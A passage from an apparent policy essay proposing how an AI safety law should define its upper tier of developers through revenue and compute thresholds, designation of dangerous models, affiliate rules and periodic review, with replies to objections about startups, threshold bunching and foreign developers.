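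The revenue threshold should count all of a company's revenue, as SB 53 does, even though Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. A company that includes AI in a search engine or an office suite could argue for years about how much of its revenue comes from AI. Counting all revenue does little harm because the retailer and companies like it never pass the technical threshold.

**Designation.** The authority should be able to put a developer of any size in the upper tier if the developer's model performs about as well as upper-tier models on tests for a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It could also weigh how many people use the model, how easily they can remove its safeguards, and how well the developer protects the model's weights. The developer should get written reasons, 30 days to respond and a fast appeal to a court. The designation should end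 after two years unless the authority renews it.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed that an authority can have such a power and not use it in time. The law should therefore set a deadline. If a panel of independent scientists warns the authority about a model, the authority would have 60 days to designate the developer or publish its reasons for not doing so. A reluctant authority could still decline to act, but it would have to defend that decision publicly.

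**Affiliates and customers.** Companies under common control should count their compute, spending and revenue together. That rule wouldn't cover a bank that pays an independent laboratory to train a model, so the laboratory should count any customer money it spends on research toward its own spending threshold. If several companies agree to train one model in turn, each should count all the compute used to train the model. A startup that downloads a published model without any agreement would still count only the compute it adds.

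**Periods.** A test based on any quarter with more than $125 million in revenue would take effect sooner than SB 53's test, which uses the preceding calendar year. Anthropic passed that figure in the first quarter of 2025 at the latest. If the upper-tier duties began 90 days after the quarter ended, they would have applied to Anthropic by the end of June 2025 instead of January 2026. The law should count planned as well as past spending and compute, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's text does for spending. A developer whose figures fall below the threshold should stay in the tier for two years or for as long as it offers a model it trained while in the tier, whichever is longer.

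The dollar thresholds should rise with inflation, and the authority should review the compute thresholds every year. Arnold and Bernardo address three common worries about letting an agency update a law. They suggest fixed review dates so that sudden changes don't upset companies' plans, a clause limiting updates to the law's original purpose so that the agency doesn't extend it to things legislators never meant to cover, and a budget for expert staff so that the agency doesn't lack expertise. The legislature could also limit each change to a factor of ten.

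The authority should also be able to propose a different measure, as Bommasani and colleagues advise. The American government kept its supercomputer metric until 2006, years after the metric had stopped serving its purpose. Replacing a measure changes a law more than updating a number does, so the legislature should approve any replacement.

### Objections and replies

New companies may find the design too expensive. A single training run could put a young company in the upper tier before it has any sales, whereas SB 53's revenue threshold would protect it until then. Investors who can pay for the run can probably pay for compliance too, so the main burden on a small team is staff time. The authority could reduce it by running some of the tests itself and by exempting developers whose models prove harmless.

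The cost will also fall on smaller companies as compute gets cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations someday costs $5 million, duties that cost $2 million a year would add 40 percent to that. The yearly review could then raise the compute threshold, and designation could be used for the few small developers whose models were dangerous. If the threshold weren't raised, the law would burden the companies that the revenue threshold was meant to protect.

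Some developers would train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations to stay out of the upper tier. This bunching does less harm than price cuts do under a revenue threshold, because using less training compute usually produces a less capable model. If better algorithms make up the difference, the test results will show it and the authority can designate the developer.

Designation makes the law less predictable, as call-in powers do for mergers. A developer below 10^25 operations could follow every rule and still receive a designation notice. Limiting designation to registered developers would solve this, but regulators then couldn't designate the startup or most distilled models. A better compromise is to start the duties only after the notice, with no penalty for earlier conduct, and to require a published test result before any designation. The developer would then know which skills could bring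 it into scope. Some uncertainty would remain, because designation is meant to cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee.

Foreign developers are a more serious problem. An American state can fine a company that has offices or customers in the state, but it can do little about one that publishes weights from abroad and earns nothing locally. Strict rules might also encourage developers to leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* raises this concern about the UK, whose market is small enough for a company to give up. A large market such as California or the EU has more leverage over companies that want to sell there, and a local-representative requirement like South Korea's gives the government someone to contact.

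The law could require cloud companies that offer free foreign models to local customers to do certain checks, such as confirming that someone has filed the danger tests. Anyone could still download the weights and run them privately. No scope threshold can prevent this, whether it is based on revenue, compute or capability, so this gap doesn't favor one design over another. It is a reason for government testers to examine important foreign models as soon as they appear, since a warning would at least give hospitals, laboratories and software companies time to strengthen their defenses.
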